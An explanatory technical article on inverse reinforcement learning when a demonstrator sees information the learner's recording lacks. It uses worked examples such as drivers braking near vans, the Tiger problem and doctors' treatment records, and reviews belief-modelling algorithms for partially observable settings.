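# Inverse reinforcement learning when the demonstrator sees what the learner does not

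## Inferring rewards from a demonstrator who sees something else

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. The reward function assigns each state and action a number for how much the agent wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives two uses for the inverse problem: a machine could learn a skill from someone who has it, and a scientist could find out what a natural system is optimising. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters,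 which Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

The demonstrator is the person, animal or machine whose behaviour is recorded, and the learner is the algorithm or analyst that infers the reward from that behaviour. Most methods assume that the two see the same world, but often they do not. The learner may then mistake a response to information for a preference. For example, a driver who brakes for a pedestrian behind a parked van can look like a driver who enjoys going slowly if the recording does not show the pedestrian. The pedestrian is a private observation, meaning something the demonstrator perceived when acting that is missing from the learner's record.

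### From rewards to behaviour and back

The usual model of the demonstrator is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s' after action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent in an MDP may be unsure what its actions will lead to, but it always knows its current state. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) write that it has "complete and perfect perceptual abilities".

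A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action. To compare actions one needs their long-run worth:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s')

Here V(s') is the value of carrying on from s'. An optimal agent always takes the action with the highest Q.

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formally define the inverse problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given an MDP without its reward function. They also assume in this definition that the learner observes every trajectory perfectly.

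"Best explains" only means something once the learner has a rule for how rewards turn into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule a behavioural model. Every method needs one, they point out, although the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour is very complex. Strict optimality makes a poor behavioural model, because people in the same recorded state do different things, and a strictly optimal agent would do so only when two actions tied. The common choice is softmax, also called Boltzmann-rational choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but not certain:

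π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_a' exp(Q(s,a')/σ)

The number σ sets the amount of noise. With two actions worth 2 and 1 and σ = 1, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time. At σ = 0.25 it does so about 98% of the time, and its choices become optimal as σ approaches zero.

Machine learning researchers usually derive this formula by giving the agent a bonus for varied behaviour. Economists derive it differently, as Rawat and Rust explain. In the economists' version, the agent adds to each Q a shock that it can see and the analyst cannot, then always takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice frequencies are exactly softmax. The standard model therefore already includes private information, but in a restricted form. The shocks average zero in every recorded state, and given the state, today's shock is independent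 of tomorrow's. A pedestrian behind a van violates both conditions, because she pushes the driver's choice in one direction and is still there a second later.

### Acting on a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that cannot see the whole state. It extends the Markov decision process with a set of observations and an observation function O(o|s'), also called the sensor model, which gives the probability that the agent receives observation o when the true state is s'. The agent never receives s' itself. Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation function depend on the last action too.

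Reacting to the latest observation alone works badly. A robot in an office building would do the same thing in every corridor that looked alike. The agent therefore keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over possible states, and chooses its actions by that. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, a correctly computed belief already holds everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

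b'(s') ∝ O(o|s') Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each next state s' given the old belief and the action. The factor O(o|s') then weights that probability by how likely the observation o is in s', and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Their own example is a corridor of four squares with a goal in square 3. The other three squares look identical. The actions EAST and WEST work with probability 0.9 and otherwise move the agent the opposite way. A move into an end wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts by believing it is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It goes EAST and does not see the goal.

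| Square | Old belief | After moving EAST | After not seeing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

The middle column gives the sum in the formula. For square 3, this is 0.9 × 0.333 for a move from square 2 plus 0.1 × 0.333 for a slip from square 4, which comes to 0.333. The probability of not seeing the goal is 0 in square 3 and 1 everywhere else, so the agent sets the entry for square 3 to 0 and divides the others by their total, 0.667. After a second EAST with no goal in sight, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent is now probably in square 4, so it has good reason to turn round.

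POMDPs don't distinguish between acting on the world and gathering information about it, because in general every action does some of both. Stopping to ask for directions also takes time, for example, and driving into a dead end also reveals something about the roads. An information-gathering action is one that the agent takes for what it reveals rather than for its direct reward, such as walking over to read a sign. A learner that leaves information out of its model can explain the walk only by adjusting the reward, so it infers that the agent finds signs rewarding in themselves.

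### Who sees what

Demonstrator and learner can differ in what they observe in several ways, which researchers often file together under "partial observability".

The demonstrator may see more than the learner. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, describe a person moving around an obstacle that the robot learner does not detect. The robot then makes the same detour when nothing is in the way. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) treats it as typical for the expert to have full information and the learner only a partial view. It presents a partial remedy, which is to give the learner a formal specification of the task in addition to the demonstrations.

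The demonstrator may also see less than the learner assumes. Suppose the corridor agent starts in square 4, next to the goal, but isn't told where it is. If it wants the goal and has the belief in the table's first column, its best first move is EAST. Assuming it then makes the best second move, it reaches the goal within two moves with probability 0.63 if it starts with EAST and 0.37 if it starts with WEST. So it pushes into the east wall, probably twice. A learner that watches through an overhead camera, and assumes the agent sees what the camera sees, infers that the agent dislikes the goal or likes the wall, because it pushes east when the goal is one step west.

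The following sections mainly cover demonstrators who see more than the learner, rather than less. In both cases, the learner is wrong about what information the demonstrator had, and this error distorts the reward it infers. The problem is easier when the demonstrator sees less, because a learner that knows the true state and the demonstrator's sensor can often work out what the demonstrator must have believed. When the demonstrator sees more, the learner has to guess at information it has no record of.

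Gaps and noise in the recording pose a separate problem, because the learner must work out what the demonstrator did rather than what it knew. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017), an intruder mostly hears a patrolling robot without seeing it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) deals with vehicles whose GPS signal is intermittent.

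### Ambiguity when everything is visible

Even a learner who sees everything cannot in general identify the reward. Ng and Russell noticed, as Arora and Doshi recount, that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every action is then optimal. Assuming softmax choice rules out that reward unless the demonstrator chooses evenly among actions, but many other rewards still fit. From choice frequencies, the learner can recover only the differences in Q between actions in the same state. With 10 states and 3 actions, that gives 20 independent numbers, while the reward function has 30. Rawat and Rust describe the remaining ambiguity exactly. For any function h of the state, replacing R(s,a) with R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s) leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, because over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state, which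 no action can change. The old and new rewards are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same recorded data. They can still predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change, so the ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to use the reward in a new setting.

Extra information can resolve this ordinary ambiguity. If the learner knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, along with the transition probabilities and the discount factor, it can recover the rewards of the other actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, also make the reward identifiable up to a constant, meaning that unlimited data of that kind would determine everything about it except that constant.

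An anchor does not remove the added problem of private observation. Suppose a warehouse worker can walk straight down an aisle or take a detour. The detour is worth 0, and the learner is given this value as an anchor. Walking straight is worth 4 when the aisle is clear and −4 when a pallet blocks it. With σ = 1, the worker walks straight on 98% of trips when the aisle is clear and on 2% when it is blocked. If pallets block the aisle on 30% of trips but the recording omits them, the learner sees the worker walk straight on 69% of all trips, and the softmax formula turns that into a value of 0.81 for walking straight. This estimate is wrong for both clear and blocked aisles, and it also differs from the average over trips, which is 1.6. More data of the same kind only narrows the uncertainty around 0.81.

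### Four answers

If the learner knows the demonstrator's sensor, it can model the demonstrator's beliefs by running the belief update itself, then look for a reward that makes the demonstrator's actions sensible given those beliefs. Choi and Kim extended inverse reinforcement learning to POMDPs in this way. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes as a limitation that they assumed full access to the transition probabilities to compute the beliefs.

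Other researchers infer the demonstrator's beliefs and rewards together, without assuming that its model of the world is correct or known. The method in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) first learns optimal policies across a space of possible internal models and subjective rewards, then selects the combination that makes the data most likely. Those data include the agent's sensory observations as well as its actions, whereas the warehouse learner does not have the demonstrator's observations.

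Researchers can also change the data by recording what the demonstrator perceived, such as where a driver was looking. To the extent that this works, the observation is no longer private to the demonstrator.

The last answer is to assume the preferences are known and treat behaviour as evidence about the scene or about what the demonstrator believed. In a tennis example given by Rawat and Rust, a professional server plausibly gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Anderson and colleagues could therefore take the reward as known and, with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, estimate how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning.

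The holders of these views disagree mainly about whether behaviour alone can separate rewards from private observations. Proofs show that it cannot without further assumptions, so much of the argument is about which assumption does the least harm: a correct sensor model, beliefs that obey Bayes' rule, a reward known in advance, or a recording that captures what the demonstrator took in. They also disagree about how badly a wrong assumption distorts the reward, which depends on what the reward is for. The figure of 0.81 is good enough to predict how often the same workers will take the detour, but a robot that has to decide what to do when it sees a pallet needs the 4 and the −4.

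## Worked cases of information read as preference

A driver brakes if a pedestrian is present and otherwise drives on. For each pass along a street, the learner's recording shows whether the driver braked and whether a van was stopped at the roadside, but not whether a pedestrian was present. A pedestrian is present on 50% of the passes with a van, perhaps because vans stop to unload where people are about, and on 2% of the passes without one. The figures are invented to illustrate how the learner infers the wrong reward.

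### The driver and the vans

In the recording, the driver brakes on 50% of the passes with a van and on 2% of the others. Suppose the learner treats each pass as a single softmax choice between braking and driving on, with σ = 1 and no later consequences. The difference in reward between the two actions is then the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

R(brake) − R(drive on) = ln(P(brake) / P(drive on))

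The log-odds of braking are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 with a van and ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 without one. The learner infers that the driver normally dislikes braking by 3.89 units but not next to a van, so it credits vans with 3.89 units of reward for braking. The correct credit is zero, because the driver always brakes when there is a pedestrian and never brakes otherwise, whether or not there is a van.

On streets like the recorded ones the inferred reward predicts braking perfectly well. The trouble starts when vans and pedestrians come apart.

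| Situation | How often the driver brakes | How often the inferred reward predicts braking |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded streets, van | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded streets, no van | 2% | 2% |
| Depot with vans and no people | 0% | 50% |
| Street with a pedestrian and no van | 100% | 2% |

A car that follows this reward in the depot brakes unnecessarily for half the vans. On the street, when there is a pedestrian and no van, it drives on 49 times out of 50. If it always takes the action with the higher reward instead of reproducing the driver's frequencies, it never brakes for the pedestrian. Adding a pedestrian detector would not help, because the learned reward has no term for pedestrians.

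The result also holds when the driver makes mistakes. If the driver brakes on 99% of passes with a pedestrian and 1% of passes without one, the learner sees braking on 50% of passes with a van and about 3% of the others, and the credit it gives vans falls only from 3.89 to 3.49.

### Where the credit goes

When an action follows a hidden cause exactly, as it does for the first driver, there is a simple formula for the credit that a recorded feature receives. It is the log odds of the hidden cause when the feature is present, minus the log odds when it is absent:

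credit = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of a pedestrian with and without a van. The formula contains no term for what the driver wants. If pedestrians stood near 80% of the vans instead of 50%, the credit would rise from 3.89 to 5.28, even though the driver had not changed. Two learners that recorded the same driver in districts with different pedestrian probabilities would therefore infer different preferences.

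In general, a learner attributes the effect of a hidden cause to whatever recorded features correlate with it. If the recording also showed school signs, and pedestrians were more common near them, the learner would attribute some of the pedestrians' effect to the signs. Learners make a similar mistake even when nothing is hidden. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin always lies to the right, so a trained agent can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. Because the coin is on the screen, a learner with more varied levels could find the right answer, but more varied streets would not help a learner whose recording omits pedestrians, since it cannot express the right answer without them.

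Sometimes the recorded features contain enough of the missing information that the gap does no harm. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a driver who is looking ahead and hears a car horn, while the learner has only video. The learner can still imitate the driver correctly because the video also shows the cars behind and to the side, though one would expect it to attribute the driver's reaction to something visible and drive badly.

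If the hidden cause correlates with nothing in the recording, the learner cannot attribute the behaviour to any recorded feature, and the behaviour looks like noise or incompetence. For example, the warehouse worker's detours look arbitrary when the recording omits the pallets.

Real behaviour contains some noise, and it matters which hidden influences the learner treats as noise. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) divides these influences into factors the expert can observe but the log may lack, and noise the expert doesn't take into account. In its model, both affect what happens next, but only the factors the expert observes enter the reward function. A reward function can therefore leave out the noise and still be correct, but not if it leaves out something the expert saw and cared about.

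### The tail light missing from drone footage

The best-known published case also comes from driving. Researchers have filmed highways from drones to collect examples of human driving. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that this footage shows the speeds and positions of a car and the one ahead of it, but not the front car's tail light, which the driver behind is watching.

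Each variable in the example is either 0 or 1. Z is the recorded traffic situation, L is the tail light, X is whether the driver accelerates, and Y is how well the driver does. Y is 1 if the driver accelerates when Z and L are equal, or does not accelerate when they differ. The driver sees both Z and L and always chooses correctly, so the average of Y is 1. But whether Z and L are equal depends on a coin flip that is independent of Z. In the recording, the driver therefore accelerates half the time in either traffic situation, apparently at random.

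A learner that copies those frequencies also accelerates at random and averages 0.5, half as well as the optimal driver whose recorded behaviour it reproduces perfectly. No other rule based on Z alone does better. A softmax learner inferring a reward from the same data would estimate a reward difference of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 in both situations, as if the driver didn't care whether to accelerate.

This example is constructed rather than measured from drone footage. In real traffic, speeds and distances soon show that the car in front is slowing, so the loss from a missing tail light would presumably be smaller. The example does establish that copying can fail this badly even with unlimited data and a faultless demonstrator.

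Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, apply inverse reinforcement learning to a variant of the case. The car in front decelerates half the time. The driver behind sees its tail light and accelerates only when the front car is not decelerating, which always keeps a good distance between the cars. The learner's data include the driver's action and the distance, but not whether the front car decelerated. The reward is also specified in advance as some positive number α for a good distance and 0 for a bad one, so only the scale of the driver's preference is unknown.

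Even with the right reward, the learner fails, because it also has to estimate how well other policies would do. The standard way is to look up in the recording what followed each action. The distance was always good, whether the driver accelerated or held back, so the learner estimates that every policy earns α, as much as the driver does, and that it may as well accelerate all the time. Doing so earns only 0.5α, because the car in front is slowing down half the time. The estimate is wrong because the recording contains only accelerations that the driver made at the right moment. A private observation can therefore distort the learner's estimates of the consequences of actions.

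Inverse reinforcement learning does well in a companion example where the hidden influence is only the driver's own error. There the distance is good exactly when the driver accelerates, which the driver does 90% of the time. The driver, and any policy that copies the driver, earns 0.9α, while inverse reinforcement learning finds the policy of always accelerating and earns α. Treating unexplained variation as error is right in this example but wrong in the one with the tail light, where the hidden influence also affects which action is best.

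Zhang and colleagues formalize that difference in a theorem. For a given diagram of which variables affect which, copying is guaranteed to match the demonstrator's performance if and only if some set of recorded variables accounts for every link between action and performance other than the action's own effect. The tail light violates this condition because it affects both the driver's action and how good that action is. If it affected only the action, copying from speeds and positions would work.

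In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023), an expert driver adjusts her speed to the highway's speed limit, the weather and the traffic, and a learner that cannot see the limit cannot imitate her. A learner inferring her reward would presumably conclude that she prefers to drive slowly around features that tend to accompany low limits, such as narrow lanes or nearby houses.

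### Doctors who look wrong a quarter of the time

Medical records are another common source of demonstrations, and researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to them to study how doctors manage sepsis, ventilation, sedation, and low blood pressure in intensive care. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose the right treatment, but the dataset doesn't include the measurement.

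Treatment B is better for three quarters of the patients and worse for the rest, but conventional inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that B has the higher reward and that 25% of the doctors act sub-optimally. With softmax and σ = 1, the inferred advantage of B is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for every patient.

A system that always chose the treatment with the higher inferred reward would give everyone B and would be wrong for 25% of patients. One that reproduced the doctors' frequencies would do worse, because it would give A to a random quarter of the patients. Most of those with low blood pressure would get B and some of the others would get A, so 37.5% of patients would get the wrong treatment, although the system's overall use of A and B would match the doctors' exactly.

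If two patients look the same in the record but got different treatments, the doctors may have been inconsistent, or the patients may have differed in some unrecorded way. Benac and colleagues note that the explanations are equally plausible given the data, and that the choice depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more. They trust the doctors, and on that basis estimate how much information must be missing.

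Hospital databases leave out things that doctors can see at the bedside, but doctors also disagree with one another and make mistakes. In general, then, an analyst can't safely trust either the records or the doctors. An analyst who assumes that every unexplained decision had a good unrecorded reason could never identify a bad decision.

### The closed café and the useless drug

The learner can also go wrong by overestimating what the demonstrator knows. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge would infer some other preference, such as a liking for walks, instead of a wish for a drink there.

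Suppose the drink is worth 5 to the person, the walk is worth −1, and the person is 90% sure that the café is open. Setting out is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, compared with 0 for staying at home, so a softmax chooser with σ = 1 sets out about 97% of the time. The learner knows that the café is closed and assumes the person knows it too. It can explain the trips only by giving the walk a reward of 3.5 instead of the true −1. The error of 4.5 is the value of the drink multiplied by the person's confidence of getting it. An assistant that relied on this estimate would have no reason to mention that the café was closed, because it would assume the person was going out for the walk.

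The other examples in the essay have more possible explanations. In one, someone takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. They may wrongly believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. Each explanation leads to a different conclusion about what the person wants, and a learner that assumes the person has full knowledge and makes no mistakes will infer that they want the side effects. In another, someone keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, and a learner that watches the key-presses infers that they intend to keep resetting passwords. Steinhardt and Evans say that this is hard to capture even with a POMDP-style model, because people forget some strings of characters and not others.

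*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how what we can infer about a person's preferences from her route depends on what she believed about a shop. A person takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her, or she may have headed for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Her route is good evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she didn't believe it was open.

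The demonstrator may also see that a restaurant is closed when the learner does not. In a task from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), an agent starts where it can see an open Chinese restaurant, walks past an open Mexican one, and reaches a room from which it can see whether a Japanese restaurant is open. It then goes back to the Chinese restaurant. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, this path fits a strong preference for Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it is open, the path fits no strong order of preference. A learner that doesn't know the Japanese restaurant is closed would therefore mistake an agent with clear preferences for an indecisive one.

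### A pedestrian who might be there

Drivers also slow down near vans when they have seen nobody, because someone might step out. In a recording, this can look like braking for a pedestrian the camera missed, but the driver has no private observation. The driver and the learner see the same van, and the driver acts on a belief that someone may be behind it.

In *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations*, Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) recorded this behaviour in a driving simulator. Twenty-four people from the Honda Research Institute drove past parked vans and trucks, with and without oncoming traffic. In practice runs, pedestrians stepped out from behind vans so that the drivers would expect it, and in the recorded runs one did so with a probability of 30%. Drivers began steering away from the parked vehicle 36 to 40 metres before reaching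 it on one-way roads, and 13 to 16 metres before reaching it when there was oncoming traffic. The size and position of the vehicle had a statistically significant effect on how they drove. All but one of the drivers hit a hidden pedestrian at least once, which is good evidence that they were responding to the risk of a pedestrian rather than to one they could see.

With such a driver, the learner is less mistaken to credit vans. Suppose the driver's reward is −3 for braking and −20 for hitting a pedestrian, and that the driver puts the chance of a pedestrian at 30% beside a van and 2% elsewhere. Braking then has an advantage of 0.3 × 20 − 3 = 3 beside a van and 0.02 × 20 − 3 = −2.6 elsewhere. The learner credits vans with the difference, 5.6 units. This predicts the driver's braking correctly on any street where the driver would hold the same beliefs, because the van does cause the braking.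 But vans matter to the driver only as a sign of where people might be, so the prediction fails in a depot that the driver knows to be empty of people, and on a street where a pedestrian is in plain view and there is no van.

The driver who sees pedestrians brakes for half the vans, with nothing in the recording to explain which half, while the driver who worries about hidden pedestrians brakes for 95% of them. Most real drivers presumably do some of both, easing off a little at every van and braking hard when they see someone. If the learner records only the average speed past vans, it can't tell how much of the slowing is due to caution and how much to seeing pedestrians. Steering away from a van may also improve the driver's view of the road, in which case it is partly a way to gather information.

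### Why good prediction does not reveal the error

The usual check on a learned model is how well it predicts data it was not trained on, and the van reward passes. Suppose one pass in ten has a van. The inferred reward then correctly predicts whether the driver will brake on 93% of new passes, and its braking probabilities, 50% with a van and 2% without, exactly match the frequencies in those passes. No model that uses only the recorded features can do better. In these data, a driver who doesn't mind braking beside vans and a driver who brakes for pedestrians are observationally equivalent, so testing on more passes from the same streets can't favour either explanation.

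A wrong account of someone's motives can predict their behaviour better than a nearly right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal but has a small error about how the task leads to it gets two days wrong, so it is right on 98%. Choosing the more accurate model means choosing the false one, which will keep predicting boring work even after a shortcut to the goal becomes available.

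They consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this, so a model with the right goal would also predict many small details that a model with the wrong goal would miss. They find this reasonable but not reassuring, and cite language modelling as a precedent. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models with this structure built in predicted the next word less well than models that treated sentences as plain sequences.

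Tests on whole sequences of actions can at least show that the model is missing something. Suppose the recording has four time steps for each pass, and any pedestrian stays put throughout. The softmax model treats each step beside a van as an independent coin flip, so it predicts four brakings in a row on about 6% of those passes, but the driver does this on 50% of them. An obvious repair is to add the driver's previous action to the recorded features. The learner can then fit the sequences, but it does so by inferring that the driver likes to continue whatever they started. It has again mistaken the driver's information for a preference, because the model still doesn't include pedestrians.

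A learned reward can predict test data accurately and still produce bad behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) shows this for a reward inferred from comparisons between pairs of behaviours instead of from demonstrations. The inferred reward predicted new comparisons about as accurately as the training comparisons, but policies trained on it did far worse under the true reward than policies trained on the true reward itself. The inferred reward also consistently scored the bad policies above the good ones, so checking the trained policy against it would not have revealed the problem either.

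## Modelling the demonstrator's beliefs when the sensor is known

A learner that knows the demonstrator's sensor can treat the demonstrator as solving a POMDP, and judge each action by the demonstrator's belief instead of by the true state. The long-run worth of action a at belief b is

Q(b,a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s,a) + γ Σ_o P(o|b,a) V(b')

Here P(o|b,a) is the probability that the next observation is o, and b' is the updated belief after a and o. The first term is the expected reward of the action itself. Information matters only in the second term, because an action that earns nothing now can lead to beliefs that help the agent choose better later. The reward function still depends only on the state and the action, so the learner can explain why the agent looks around without assigning a reward to looking.

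### Listening for a tiger

The standard small example is Tiger. In the version in MIT's *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains* (2023), a set of lecture slides, a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. The agent can instead listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The tiger stays where it is until the agent opens a door. Suppose that a new round then begins and that γ = 0.75.

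Opening a door at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. If the agent listens and hears a growl on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door is still worth only 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. So it listens again. A second growl on the left raises the belief to 0.97 and the value of opening to about 6.7. A growl on the right instead would return the belief to 0.5.

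| Growls so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Opening the right door: this step | Opening the right door: long run | Listening: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | −43.5 | 1.9 |
| One, left | 0.85 | −6.5 | −5.0 | 3.9 |
| Two, both left | 0.97 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 6.2 |

The long-run columns include later rounds. The best policy is to listen until one side is two growls ahead, then open the other door.

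Now suppose the learner can see the tiger and assumes that the agent can too. On average the agent listens 2.7 times per round, and it opens the safe door in 97% of rounds. If the learner fits softmax choice with σ = 1 and already knows that the safe door is worth 10, it infers that listening is worth 10 + ln(2.68/0.97) = 11.0 and the tiger 10 + ln(0.03/0.97) = 6.5. The true values are −1 and −100. A machine that maximised the inferred reward would listen forever, and it would treat the tiger as a good outcome. The learner gets the tiger wrong because it takes the agent's rare mistakes as evidence that the agent doesn't much mind the tiger.

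A learner that models the agent's beliefs can explain the listening without assuming that the agent enjoys it, and can also predict how the behaviour would change. If the agent's hearing were perfect, it would listen once and open a door. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were only 10, the agent would need to hear only one growl, even at 85% accuracy. An agent that listened for pleasure would have no reason to stop sooner in either case. The best argument for the approach is that the reward stays the same when the agent's information changes, so the learner can use it to predict what the agent would do with a better sensor, or to act for the agent using a sensor of its own.

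Information-gathering actions also matter outside toy problems. *BEAC* (2025) trains robots to manipulate objects they cannot see, using demonstrations that mix exploring with doing the task. It learns a policy instead of a reward, so it can copy the exploring without modelling the reason for it.

### From a known policy to a reward

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, developed algorithms based on this model. In their first setting, the learner receives the demonstrator's complete policy. This can happen when engineers have written rules for a spoken dialogue system by hand but don't know what reward function would justify them.

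The policy is a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node has an action and, for each observation, an arrow to the next node. The best Tiger policy needs five nodes, three for listening (neither side ahead, left ahead by one, right ahead by one) and two for opening the doors.

The value of following a fixed controller is a linear function of the unknown rewards. If the controller is worth at least as much as some alternative at a given belief, the true reward must therefore satisfy a linear inequality. The learner could list every such inequality for an MDP with finitely many states and actions, but a POMDP has infinitely many beliefs and alternative policies. Choi and Kim therefore check only beliefs that the controller reaches, and only alternatives that depart from it by one step.

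Even that list can be very long. Changing the action and all the outgoing arrows at one node gives 375 alternatives in Tiger. A theorem about dynamic programming, which guarantees that a single update improves any controller that isn't optimal, cuts the list to 75. The witness theorem, from Kaelbling and colleagues, lets the learner redirect one arrow at a time for actions the controller already uses, which leaves 39. Without these reductions, the method could not run on Heaven/Hell, a navigation problem with 11 possible observations. They shrink its list from 4.6 × 10¹⁵ alternatives to 3,260, and the computation takes about six seconds.

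A reward that passes these tests may still fail against some alternative or belief that the learner left out, so the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Many rewards also pass, including zero everywhere. To select one, Choi and Kim maximise

(sum of the controller's margins over the alternatives) − λ Σ |R(s,a)|

subject to the inequalities and a limit on the size of each reward. The first term favours rewards under which the demonstrator's choices are clearly best, and the second favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. As everything is linear, standard software solves the problem quickly.

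In Tiger the selected reward for listening was 0 instead of −1. An optimal agent behaves the same if every reward shifts by the same amount, so Choi and Kim could restate the result as −1 for listening, 5.68 for the safe door and −100 for the tiger. This produces the same policy as the true reward, with a long-run value of 1.93. A reward with 3.05 for listening and the other two values exactly right is numerically closer to the truth, but its optimal policy earns only 1.02. Choi and Kim therefore score a learned reward by how well its optimal policy does under the true one.

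By that measure the method succeeded on four of five test problems. It failed on Rock Sample, in which a rover uses a noisy long-range sensor to decide which rocks to collect. The policy it produced there earned 13.4 less than the demonstrator's, which earned about 21.1. The demonstrator's policy was optimal under the learned reward, but so was a much worse one.

The selection rule can also bring back the mistake that modelling beliefs was meant to remove, which is inferring that the agent values information for its own sake. In a 5 × 5 grid where the only true reward is at the goal, the learned reward included small bonuses for moves on the demonstrator's route just before the goal. In Heaven/Hell, the agent knows its position but has to visit a priest to find out which of two places is heaven. The true reward is +1 for heaven and −1 for hell. The learned reward instead gave +1 for particular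 moves, and Choi and Kim write that it "exactly describes" the expert's behaviour, including the visit to the priest. This suggests that some of those bonuses lie on the way to the priest, and if so, the learned reward repeats the mistake. A correct model of beliefs allows the right explanation, but the selection rule still has to pick it over others that fit.

### From recorded trajectories

More often the learner has only examples of behaviour. In Choi and Kim's second setting, the learner is given the demonstrator's actions and observations and uses them to compute the belief at every step. The reward is now a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the rover samples a bad rock. The learner guesses the weights, solves the POMDP to find the best policy for them, compares that policy with the demonstrations, adjusts the weights, and repeats.

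One version compares the values of the two policies at the beliefs in the data. Two others compare feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects, and were more reliable. With 2,000 trajectories per experiment, both matched the demonstrator's value of 8.64 on Heaven/Hell with every set of features, while the version that compared values fell to 5.70 with one set. On Rock Sample, all three came within about 5% of the demonstrator when the features grouped situations exactly by their true reward. With 1,024 features, one for each state and action, the versions based on feature expectations earned 17.8 and 19.1, and the version based on values lost 26.4 after running for more than eight hours. The best results on Rock Sample therefore depended on giving the learner features that already revealed much of the true reward's structure.

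The demonstrators in these tests were also computer-generated policies, solved for the same POMDP that the learner used. They updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule and acted on them nearly optimally. The experiments therefore show that the algorithms can work when their assumptions hold, but not how well they would work with human demonstrators. The largest problem had 129 states. On average, solving POMDPs for candidate rewards took 79% of the computing time.

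### Larger problems and task specifications

*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* addressed the size limit and the demonstrators' imperfections. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) developed the method further and added a robot simulation.

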